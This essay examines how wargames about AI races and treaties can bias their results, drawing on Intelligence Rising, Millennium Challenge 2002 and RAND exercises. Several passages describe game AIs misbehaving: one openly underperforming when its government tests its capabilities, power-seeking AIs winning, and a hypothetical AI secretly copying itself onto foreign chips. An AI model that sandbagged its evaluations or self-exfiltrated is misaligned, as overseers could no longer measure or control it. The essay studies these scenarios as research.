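Economists have used the prisoner's dilemma to study the temptation to break an agreement in the final round. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but they both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

When the same two people play a game repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate because the other can retaliate in the next round. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a selfish player defects in it. If both players expect that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. In theory, selfish players who know when the game ends never cooperate.

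Real people do cooperate, but usually not to the end. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 German students played 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new opponent each time. In the fifth game, only five of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds in a row, but in the last game 17 did. Such pairs usually then defected until the end. The students also learned to defect sooner. The round in which they intended to defect first fell from an average of 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th.

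*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) varied the length of the game and the payoffs. In the difficult version, players gained more by defecting against a cooperator and lost more by cooperating with a defector. Students in New York played up to 30 games each. The table shows the results from the 16th game onwards.

| Version | Cooperated in first round (%) | Cooperated in last round (%) | Average round of first defection |
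|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 88.2 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 57.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 45.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 19.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round, no matter how well the game had started. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation that survived the first round also broke down earlier as players gained experience. The most common round for a first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

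The number of rounds affected cooperation from the start. In the easy version, each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22. In an eight-round game, a player might either always defect or cooperate until the other player defects. Against someone who cooperates in the same way, cooperating earns 408 points and always defecting earns 336. Against someone who always defects, cooperating first earns 295 and always defecting earns 312. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if there is at least a 19% chance that the other player will cooperate too. With only four rounds, that chance must be at least 41%. A slowdown game with four moves might therefore produce less cooperation than one with eight, even if the treaty is the same.

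Selten and Stoecker found that students who played the same game 25 times had to learn to cooperate before they discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. Most wargamers don't repeat a game that often, so the effect may be weaker among them. Someone playing a wargame for the first time may never think about the last move, while a consultant who has played twenty probably will.

Wargamers also usually decide in teams. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two defected earlier than individuals. But in a study by Mao and others, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, about 40% never defected first, even when this cost them a lot.

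A late defection may be realistic. The ten-year slowdown has a known last year, and Firm B's real executives might well start secret training in year nine. Organisers can test whether teams are reacting to the end of the game or the end of the treaty by changing when the game stops. If teams defect in year five or six of games that stop at year six, they are probably reacting to the end of the game. If teams still defect around year nine in games that continue to year fourteen, the treaty's expiry is a better explanation.

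### Players who already know about AI risk

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. The game's designers wanted to explore possible futures and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Many players already took these risks seriously. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

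The facilitators also saw players' knowledge of AI risk grow between 2020 and 2024. In their experience, better-informed players focused more on races and the difficulties of cooperation. This was an impression they had not measured, and they had filled in reports on only 17 of the games.

In almost every game, at least one actor championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect the players' own views or a team's cynical bid for influence. So many players already worried about AI that it would have been surprising if nobody had taken up the cause. But knowing the warnings didn't lead any team to delay deploying its most advanced system because of safety fears, even though caution mattered most at that point.

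Knowing the usual story may also lead players to misread each other. In one tabletop exercise by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the player acting as the West's AI had decided, without the other players knowing, that the AI was aligned, meaning it shared human goals. Whenever Western governments tried to find out what it could do, the AI announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Afterwards, its player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

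This account is second-hand, and the players' reaction may have had little to do with fiction. An AI that openly refused to show its abilities would alarm even people who had never heard of a rogue AI. The case that familiar stories misled the players would be stronger if people who didn't know those stories had seen the same messages and trusted the AI.

Players sometimes depart from the usual ending as well. In another exercise, misaligned AIs refused to build far more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. Some players might choose such a twist to be original, but the AIs' motive is plausible, so the analyst shouldn't dismiss the outcome just because it is unusual.

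Players may give too little attention to less familiar plots. Players of Intelligence Rising often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. They may have been right, but the facilitators point out that the East India Company was once dominant. In the slowdown game, Firm A's team might never consider defying its own government because the stories the players know are all about a race between countries.

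### Leaders know the stories too

Real leaders have read and watched many of the same stories as the players. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager accidentally hacks into the American nuclear command system and nearly starts a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Schneider and colleagues, the film inspired President Ronald Reagan to order a major review of the real system's digital weaknesses. A presidential directive that followed in 1984 warned that foreign countries were already making extensive use of technology that could exploit such systems.

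After Reagan's reaction to the film, a game would have been less realistic if its president had never imagined such an attack. Likewise, it would be strange if nobody on Firm B's team had ever thought about a rogue AI. Players' knowledge of AI risk biases a game only if the real decision-makers know or believe something different. Effective altruists may be a good choice to play a firm whose executives share their worries, but a poor choice to play State A's new government, which won an election by campaigning against the treaty.

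The direction of the bias depends on which lesson players take from stories about AI races. Players who expect a race to end in disaster may try harder to save the treaty, while those who have learned from the same stories that rivals always cheat may want to leave it before their rivals do.

This defence doesn't cover what players know about the game itself. Reagan had seen a story about a hacker, but he had no reason to think that somebody had scheduled a hacking attack for that afternoon. Real presidents get some hints of this kind, because officials choose what goes into their briefings, but unlike players, they don't know that events will stop at a set time. *WarGames* also influenced what Reagan wanted investigated, rather than a decision during a crisis.

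### Hiding the plot and measuring its effect

Organisers can disguise a scenario, as Green did with his real disputes. Schneider and colleagues invented both countries in their game, partly so that players wouldn't rely on one real conflict. Even so, 59% of players said they had thought of a particular country. Their answers ranged from India and Pakistan to Venezuela, and the researchers found no pattern linking individual runs to particular real conflicts.

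The slowdown game is harder to disguise. If the organisers replaced AI with an unnamed industrial process, players would bring fewer AI stories to the game, but a chip engineer could no longer spot ways to hide chips. The organisers could instead run the normal game alongside one about a ten-year ban on dangerous virus research, with similar rewards for cheating and similar chances of getting caught. If the two treaties collapsed about equally often, stories about AI probably didn't cause the result.

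A smaller change is to add several harmless clues to the brief. If State A's team sees ten odd electricity readings and knows that most such readings are harmless, it can't assume that any one of them reveals the plot.

Hiding the end of the game should reduce last-round defections. In an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, described by Embrey and colleagues, people cooperated much more in the first round when the game ended at random than when they knew which round was last, even though the expected length was the same. A control team could roll a die after each move and stop on a six. Games would last six moves on average, but one in six would end after the first move. The team could avoid that by drawing a secret number of moves, between five and nine, beforehand. The organisers would also have to book the players for longer than the game needs, because players who know when they have to leave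 can guess which move will be the last.

Before reading the brief, players could privately write down how likely they think the treaty is to last and which result they think the organisers expect. If players defect more often when they predict a collapse, their expectations may be influencing their play, or they may understand the treaty's weaknesses better. The second answer helps to separate these explanations. If players who made the same prediction defect more often when they think the organisers expect a collapse, demand characteristics are a likely cause. Half the groups should skip these questions, since asking about a collapse could suggest one.

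Organisers could also compare informed players with newcomers. Intelligence Rising offers little basis for this comparison, because at least 39 of its 43 games included experts in the field. Newcomers would know less about chips and might overlook ways to cheat, so a fairer test would teach them all the same technical facts but tell only half of them the familiar stories about AI races and rogue AI. If that half broke the treaty much more often, the organisers would need to find out whether the real leaders of States A and B believe those stories too.

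## How far do the organisers and the casting decide the result?

Telling only half the teams the familiar AI stories would show how much those stories affect the result. But the same organisers would have written the treaty, chosen the players and ruled on the moves for both halves, so the experiment couldn't show the organisers' influence. Rubel's simplest example of a game artefact is an umpire who looks up a battle in the wrong table, so that every later decision is based on the mistake.

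He warns against excusing such mistakes as the fog of war. Suppose the control team accidentally sends State A the electricity readings for the wrong site, and State A leaves the treaty because of them. Real governments also act on bad intelligence, but this clerical error doesn't model how often or why they do.

### A catalogue of failures

Around 2003, Rubel wrote an essay on five ways people misuse wargames. His colleague Stephen Downes-Martin expanded it into a list of about twenty failures. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, a joint study by CNA and the Naval War College, include both. The list has five groups:

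- **Purpose.** The event has no clear objectives, or objectives that no game could meet, or isn't a game at all. Rubel's test is whether the report describes events or only what people said.
- **Politics.** The organisers have settled the outcome beforehand, or the players are unqualified or afraid to contradict their institution.
- **Design.** The players don't know the equipment, or the scenario ignores political limits and consequences.
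- **Assessment.** The umpires oversimplify, or make rulings that nobody writes down.
- **Analysis.** The organisers announce that the game proved their idea, reject awkward findings or never ask the players for their reasons.

The contributors built this list from games they remembered going wrong, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. They also define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, and accept that winning support for a doctrine can be a realistic objective. By that definition, a game designed to win support for the slowdown treaty could be healthy and still provide no evidence that the treaty would last.

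### Fixing a result by accident

Leaving a goal out of the scenario can decide the result. Weuve and colleagues mention players who win a game by starting a global war, because the designers thought the need to avoid one was too obvious to state. If the organisers tell Firm B's team to become the world's leading AI firm but don't tell it to stay within the law, the team will probably cheat.

The timetable also affects the result, because military games almost always have to finish on a set date and directors skip ahead to the phases they want to see. Rubel points out that the umpires must then assume what the players would have decided in between, so the umpires write part of the game's story. In a slowdown game that covers a decade in only four moves, the control team would make most of the decisions.

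The list of permitted moves can have the same effect. Suppose State A's team can only comply, cheat or withdraw. A real government that disliked the cap would probably try to renegotiate it first. Without that option, some teams will withdraw, and the treaty will look more fragile than it is.

Rules can also reveal to players what is about to happen. One naval officer playing a computer game turned on his ships' radars only when the program switched from two-minute to 30-second turns, because he knew the change meant that missiles were coming. Similarly, if the control team asks Firm B where its chips are only in rounds with a surprise inspection, the players can tell from the question that an inspection is coming.

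Errors in adjudication can go unnoticed for years. In one game for students at the war colleges, the American side's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually found that the computer model gave their aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that predated infrared sensors and night-vision goggles. Human umpires can also distort a game when they choose the situation they need for the next round and then invent events that would lead to it. Rubel thinks such a game can still expose flaws in a plan, but it can't show who would win. If the organisers need a treaty to be in force for an afternoon session about year eight, its survival in year four of the game isn't evidence that it would survive in reality.

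After play ends, the write-up can change the apparent result. Downes-Martin estimates that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone collects it immediately. If Firm B's team stayed honest only because it hadn't read the page about chips abroad, an analyst who never asked the players for their reasons might credit the inspectors.

### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

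Downes-Martin (2014) argues in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor regularly damage games by interfering with them. These people have the authority to change the design but usually lack the skill. Even those who once designed games have since spent years managing people.

The organisers also have a conflict of interest. Downes-Martin borrows three warning signs from David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud. In nearly every case of fraud, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to repeat an experiment exactly. All three could easily apply to people with a stake in a wargame.

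His evidence is his own experience. He watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. Another time, a sponsor's staff told him their boss's top priority, but when he insisted on meeting the sponsor, the sponsor flatly contradicted them.

Downes-Martin wants directors to ask sponsors in person what they want from the game and why. He would also pay for games from a budget the sponsor doesn't control, and record in the report any change someone forces through during play. These are good rules, but agreeing on the objective doesn't help if the objective is biased. If State A's government asks for a game about how the slowdown will fail, a conscientious director will produce examples of failure. Rubel therefore wants disinterested sponsors, or at least disinterested analysts. He doubts that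 contractors can be disinterested, because they hope for another contract.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In summer 2002, the US military's Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise set in 2007. It combined computer simulation with live exercises and involved 13,500 service members. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information would let American forces win quickly. The American side, Blue, faced Red, a country resembling Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, promised "free play" in which Red could win.

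Blue opened with an ultimatum whose last demand was surrender. Van Riper concluded that war was coming and struck first. He fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent speedboats full of explosives at the fleet. Within about ten minutes Blue had lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier.

The control team then put most of them back. Van Riper described this in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. The control team counted only four ships as destroyed, basing the number on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. It also intervened before and after the attack:

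| Red's plan | Control team's ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lay mines and fire on American ships in the 17 days before play began | Refused | Blue couldn't revise its orders during that time |
| Have terrorists shoot down an aircraft bringing in Blue's forces | Refused | The computer handling the deployment couldn't stop or change its run |
| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | Refused twice | It was out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise |
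| Defend four disputed islands | Red had to surrender two | Blue didn't have enough forces to attack all four |
| Keep Red's commander hidden | The control team scripted his location and death | Blue couldn't find him |

From 29 July, the exercise director also sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to switch on its air defences so that Blue could find and destroy them. Van Riper gave up his command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

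General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Millennium Challenge as an experiment, which organisers may adjust to see what happens, rather than a free contest between two teams (Nextgov, 2002). Kernan also had real troops waiting to practise a landing in a 36-hour window, and they couldn't do it realistically if the fleet had been sunk. Zenko adds that Van Riper distrusted the concepts from the start and set out to show their faults.

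Umpires can have good reason to revive a sunk ship. In a Japanese wargame before Midway, they brought back a carrier that a lucky dice roll had sunk, and Rubel defends the decision because that type of bombing had rarely hit ships. Nate Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an adjudicator in 2002 made a similar argument, ruling that Red's attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war.

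The staff later found a software fault that had helped Red by preventing Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the expert who had assessed the losses removed every hit by air-launched missiles, this saved only one cruiser. The attack therefore didn't depend on the fault to succeed, though it was still only one attack in one game.

The organisers' main mistake came afterwards, when officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The command admitted in its own report, which became public about a decade later, that the organisers had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted" and Blue's victory was certain. An experiment adjusted in this way can still give troops useful practice, but it can't show that a concept works against an enemy who is trying to win. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) calls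 the exercise a "poster child" for how not to run a wargame, though Anderson had served on the Red team and so wasn't a neutral judge.

The organisers had a stake in the result, and Van Riper thought they had rigged the exercise to prove what they wanted. But many of the reasons in his report are mundane, such as a shortage of staff, a busy computer or a fixed date for a live landing. Together, these could have produced a Blue victory even if nobody had set out to arrange one.

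The slowdown game could have the same problem. Suppose State B bombs Firm A's main data centre on the first morning and the treaty collapses, but the organisers have booked a dozen officials until Friday. Restarting would be sensible, as long as the report counts the morning as a complete game that ended in collapse.

### Officials, experts and students

The evidence on whether different kinds of people play differently is thin. American officials played more cautiously than Stanford students, but they may only have been protecting their careers. In Green's nurses' dispute, only two groups of experienced players can be compared with students. Neither comparison included ordinary members of the public.

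Drawing on experience, Weuve and colleagues advise that a former ambassador could plausibly play the American president in a game about NATO, but a junior naval officer probably couldn't. People playing far above their own level tend to return to the kinds of decisions they are used to making. A chip engineer cast as Firm B's chief executive, for example, might focus on arranging servers instead of running the company.

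Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a similar pattern in Intelligence Rising, where players with technical backgrounds concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. Depending on their backgrounds, players could therefore treat the same treaty as an engineering contest or a negotiation.

Teams may also behave differently from individuals, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment where pairs defected earlier than single players. Much depends on how a team decides. Suppose each player independently has a 20% chance of wanting to cheat. One person playing Firm B then cheats 20% of the time. A team of five that decides by majority vote, without changing each other's minds, cheats 6% of the time. If any of the five can cheat alone, the team cheats 67% of the time. If the organisers don't set a decision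 rule, whoever talks most determines how the team decides.

### Playing a foreign government

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their players, who came mostly from Europe and the United States, were much more comfortable in Western roles than as China or a Chinese firm. The researchers saw no clear sign that confident players were more accurate. Even Americans struggled to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

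Some of the game's patterns are hard to interpret. Players acting as the Chinese government, for example, tended to prioritise making AI safe. That could be a good guess at what Beijing would do, or it could be what Western players interested in AI risk would do in its place. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight were entirely online.

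Mirror imaging means assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. In Millennium Challenge, control staff assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. Red was using couriers for its most sensitive messages, but the staff accepted this only after detailed briefings.

Organisers can impose their own picture of a foreign leader by ruling that a move is out of character, as they did with the nerve gas. Van Riper replied that the specialists who created the character had clearly made him willing to use it. An umpire sometimes has to stop an absurd move, but a veto like this can also remove the surprises the game was meant to reveal.

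The organisers of the slowdown game could ask former State B officials to play State B in some runs and foreign specialists to play it in others. If the treaty lasted with one group and collapsed with the other, the casting would probably have mattered more than the treaty's terms. Outside experts could also judge State B's moves without knowing how each game ended.

### Playing a firm

A firm is harder to play in a wargame than it looks because the people in it want different things. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three players sharing one brief are unlikely to produce that kind of internal conflict.

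Teams in Intelligence Rising most often had two or three players, and they generally portrayed AI firms as less responsible than either government. Real firms may well behave that way. But a small team can also agree on a reckless plan and keep it secret more easily than a company can. Suppose secret training at Firm B needs 50 employees, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that nobody reports it in the first year is 36%, compared with 94% if the training needed only three people.

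The organisers could instead divide Firm B into a chief executive, a board member, an investor and a senior engineer, each with a private brief. The players would also need real powers, so that the board could dismiss the chief executive, the investor could withhold money and the engineer could go to the inspectors. Millennium Challenge did something like this with Red's leadership. A former ambassador played the head of Red's government, and he and Van Riper hid their intentions from each other. Van Riper confirmed this only at the end, when he read the ambassador's notes.

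### What to ask of a game report

In 2002, the public could learn from the press that Red's commander was angry, but not the full list of rulings or the reasons for them. A report on a slowdown game should let readers check the organisers' influence for themselves. Most professional military games promise not to attribute remarks to named players, but a report can describe roles and backgrounds without giving names. It should include:

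- **The rules and briefs.** Readers need each team's stated aims, the moves it could make and any that the organisers ruled out.
- **The full record of moves.** This includes secret orders, and the reasons players gave before they knew what would happen.
- **The rulings.** For each one, the report should give the method, the umpire's reason and the result before anyone adjusted it. It should also say who asked for any change during play.
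- **The sponsor's role.** The report should say who paid, who chose the question, and who could change the design or edit the findings.
- **The players.** Readers should know who played each role, what experience they had, how the organisers recruited them and how each team made decisions.
- **The number of runs.** The count should include trials, restarts and games that the organisers abandoned. If the treaty collapses in one game out of ten, organisers who play ten games have a 65% chance of getting at least one collapse to write about.

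## What have games about advanced AI shown about defection?

Of the published games about advanced AI, Intelligence Rising most resembles the slowdown game. States and firms with conflicting aims race to build the most powerful system, can act in secret, and occasionally sign a treaty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in all. Agreements to slow down were rare, and somebody usually broke them. The paper explains the rules in enough detail for readers to judge how much of this behavior came from the players and how much from the rules.

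### How Intelligence Rising works

The game grew out of free-form role-plays that began in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early structured version for eight players. The United States and China each had a president and a defence minister, and Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. Later games varied in size and sometimes used Microsoft or Baidu, but usually kept the four-team format.

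Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results at once. Each team gets two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. It can keep either kind of move secret. Four scores track the team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and the facilitator uses them to decide whether an action works.

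The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, a system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The victory conditions reward teams for building up power and reaching the top of the tree, but under some conditions everyone loses.

A dice roll determines whether a radically transformative system is safe. If several teams deploy one, each team rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. Facilitators usually roll even if every party has kept an agreement to wait for safe AI. The outcome of a game therefore doesn't show whether a treaty held.

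### Treaties that somebody broke

After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it is complying or trying to defect. The facilitator also tells each party how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort went into verification. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, at least one party with a lot of research capacity usually defects.

Asking players whether they will break a treaty catches secret cheating, but it also suggests cheating to every player. A real chief executive might go months without thinking about breaking a treaty, whereas a player has to answer yes or no. Some may say yes because the question makes defection sound like a normal move. Organisers could test for this effect by asking the question in only half the games. In the other half, players could still cheat through ordinary secret orders.

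Counting the treaties that at least one party breaks can also make players seem less trustworthy than they are. If each of four parties independently complies three times out of four, at least one will defect from 68% of treaties. That is the right figure for a treaty that collapses at the first breach, but a treaty that could survive one defection would do much better with the same players.

Limiting each government to two policy actions every two years probably makes cheating easier. In these games, American firms often acted without their government's knowledge, yet players rarely prioritized auditing them. If an audit takes one of these actions, the government has only one left for everything else in that period, whereas a real government can run an inspectorate while doing hundreds of other things. Players might therefore neglect inspections in a game like this even if they thought them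 essential.

Many of the agreements were also hurried. Races often ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed. When teams did sign an agreement, defections often led to cyber attacks or military conflict in the closing minutes. Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect such defections near the end of a game. The facilitators think the best chance of success is to recognise the problem early, build trust for years and then sign a treaty with rigorous verification. The ten-year slowdown is more like that than like a deal made in the last half hour, so the broken deals may be weak evidence about it.

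Another feature of the earlier free-form games could have affected treaties. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious, and suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. This is sensible advice because real actors do surprise people. But if four teams each take two actions in each of four turns, there will be about three such surprises, and one may be enough to end a treaty. Anyone who gives players this advice should record which moves the players considered unlikely.

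### Attacks on the leader

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the one in front to stop it from reaching the top of the technology tree. A bloc was usually a state and a firm from that country. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet to halt or steal its research. Theft of AI systems or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

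Gruetzemacher and colleagues think fear explains much of this. A state about to lose the race may expect the winner to dominate it permanently, so it may feel justified in taking a terrible risk. The facilitators often saw strong safety work come to nothing because a state that had fallen behind started a conflict. Over the years, they came to believe that success depends on an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states, whoever wins.

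But the game also gives the runner-up a simpler reason to attack. The facilitators describe it as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss, and a team about to lose has nothing to save its cyber power for. Acton's distinction between motives matters here because a guarantee of independence might calm a frightened government but would not deter a player who just wants to win. Organisers could tell these motives apart by giving some runners-up such a guarantee without changing the victory conditions. If those teams attacked much less often, fear was probably a large part of the motive.

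Players also seemed to find cyber attacks more acceptable than military ones. The facilitators noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces, possibly because teams could do it in secret. This suggests that inspectors for the slowdown treaty could miss preparations for sabotage if they count only chips.

### Why nobody waited

The teams' refusal to delay deployment over imminent safety concerns is the clearest result in the paper, because the facilitator explicitly offered them the choice in almost every game. People playing this game very rarely wait. If teams faced the choice in 30 games and had a 10% chance of waiting each time, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no delays at all.

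It's much less clear that a real firm would behave the same way. A real firm can postpone a launch by three months to fix the problem, but a team on the final turn has no later chance to launch, so waiting means giving up.

Waiting may also do less good than it seems to. Suppose Firm A and Firm B are both about to deploy, and each system has a 70% chance of being safe. If both deploy, the chance of a good ending is 49%. If only Firm B deploys, the chance rises to 70%, but Firm B wins. Firm A's player would have to care a good deal about the ending to accept losing, and the ending is only a story the facilitator tells at the end of the game.

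Some teams paused earlier in the game, before anyone reached the top of the tree. The facilitators say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they suspect this caution was less realistic. Players were evidently willing to stop in some circumstances, so they likely refused at the end partly because it was the last turn. Adding two unannounced turns after the first deployment decision would test this. If teams still refused to wait when they could deploy later, that would be considerably more worrying.

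### What came from the rules and what from the players

The paper lists its recurring patterns beside the rules connected with them, which is unusually helpful. The last column of the table uses that information to give a judgement of where the main findings on defection came from. It is only a judgement because nobody has yet played the game with the relevant rules changed one at a time.

| Finding | What the rules contributed | What the players contributed | Main source |
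|---|---|---|---|
| Few teams agreed to slow down | Victory conditions reward getting ahead, and AI advances quickly | They left negotiations late | Both |
| Somebody usually broke an agreement | The facilitator asks each party whether it will defect | They could all have answered that they would comply | Both |
| Most players deceived others | Every team may make secret moves | They made false public promises and accused others of cheating | Both |
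| Runners-up often attacked the leader | A losing team has little to gain by holding back | They chose to attack rather than bargain or accept defeat | Both |
| No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns | The game is nearly over and deployment may bring victory | They refused an explicit offer to wait | Mostly the rules |
| Governments fell behind the firms | The designers made this happen unless governments act early | They mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared | Mostly the rules |
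| The Chinese state and firm acted as one | Nationalising a firm is easier in China | They sat together and planned together without being told to | Mostly the players |
| Changes of US president disrupted agreements | Dice decide an election every two turns | They decided how the new president would behave | Both |

A finding that comes mostly from a game's rules may still be true, but the game isn't evidence for it. The designers made governments slow because they thought real governments would be slow. They may be right, but playing the game doesn't test that assumption.

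It is particularly hard to tell how much the players shaped the result about elections. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher says the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The facilitators found changes from a Democrat to a Republican especially disruptive, but players portrayed new Republican presidents in very different ways. The result may partly reflect what the players, drawn largely from groups interested in AI risk, expect of each party. It still gives the drafters of the slowdown treaty a reason to check whether State A's next president could withdraw with a signature, because an election would then threaten the treaty no matter who won.

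### Three facilitators' memories

The same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games and wrote the paper with a fourth author. They admit to "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also shared lessons while running the games, so their reporting the same pattern is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Each had to decide on the spot whether an action worked, and they differed slightly in how they judged the safety of an advanced system.

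To limit the problem, the fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games, led the review, and the facilitators wrote separate lists of observations before comparing them. They could refresh their memories with forms for 17 games and client reports for about a quarter of the 43. For many of the other games they relied on memory alone, so they were more likely to recall a treaty that ended in a missile strike than one that everyone kept.

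The paper therefore relies on words like "often" and "usually" where an analyst would want numbers. If five of the 43 games had a treaty and somebody defected in four of those five, "usually" would be accurate, but the 95% confidence interval for the defection rate would run from about 28% to 99%. The forms already asked facilitators to rate how prominent agreements, espionage and military threats were in each game. Publishing those ratings for the 17 games, with each party's secret answer where there was a treaty, would make the paper much more useful.

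The game's designers built it mainly to teach, and they made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality so that players would feel how quickly things might change. Real progress later came closer to the game's pace than they had expected. Even so, a faster pace gives players less time to negotiate a treaty and test whether inspections work before the top system arrives.

### Who asks for the pause

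The AI Futures Project has run exercises centred on a pause in AI development. In a variant called Plan A, the American government is more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In another, called Optimal China, the Chinese government is the one that is more worried and more competent than expected, and it considers both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players play their actors roughly as they expect those actors to behave.

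One player took part in a game of Plan A and a game of Optimal China. In the Plan A game, the pause succeeded and the humans won easily. The AIs easily won the Optimal China game. China couldn't persuade even an economic partner like Brazil to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid of opposing the United States.

The player attributed this to China's weak bargaining position. The United States had far more computing power and could expect to win the race if talks failed, so China had little to offer it. When the United States asked for the pause, China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future.

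In the slowdown example, suppose State A values winning the race at 100, an equal share under a treaty at 50 and a catastrophe at zero. It is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, racing has an expected value of 80 and it refuses the treaty. If it puts the risk at 60%, racing has an expected value of only 40 and it prefers the treaty. State B expects to lose the race, so it would sign in either case. The treaty therefore depends mainly on what State A believes about the risk.

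Two games can't establish this idea, useful as it is. In these games, the player acting as the AI draws its goals from a range that includes friendly and hostile ones. The AI in the Optimal China game was very power-seeking, so the draw may account for part of the difference. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrived. One of the organisers thought China could have done better by pushing harder for a deal early in the game. Another group of players, starting two years earlier, might have reached a deal.

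Plan A also assumes the hardest part, an American government that wants a pause and is good at arranging one, so success in the game is not evidence of how likely such a government is. The game can test what happens next, such as whether other countries sign and whether the firms obey. But an early success is weak evidence that a pause would last ten years, through several elections and perhaps a recession. The organisers could test this by playing Plan A again with a new president in year four who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

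### One government in a room

RAND's Day After AGI series is named for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 runs using nine scenarios. In each two-hour exercise, a group discusses an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In most of the published accounts, the players act as the American president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. After the players recommend a response, they receive new scripted developments in the second turn.

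These exercises aren't wargames by Sabin's two conditions, because all the participants belong to the same government and the crisis continues as written whatever they recommend. Nobody plays Beijing, so Beijing can't cheat. The exercises can still show how a government might react if it thought somebody had cheated.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and water systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was an AI acting on its own, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to stop it from spreading. They thought doing both would be very hard.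 In the second turn, players learn that AI agents were responsible.

A slowdown treaty could fail in the same way without anyone defecting. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto chips in State B without its owners' knowledge, and State A's satellites detect the heat. If State A concludes that State B is cheating, it may leave a treaty that State B has kept. The treaty should therefore specify how the parties will jointly investigate an unexplained training run and how long they must wait before retaliating. RAND's players similarly thought their own government needed a much faster way to find out who was behind an attack.

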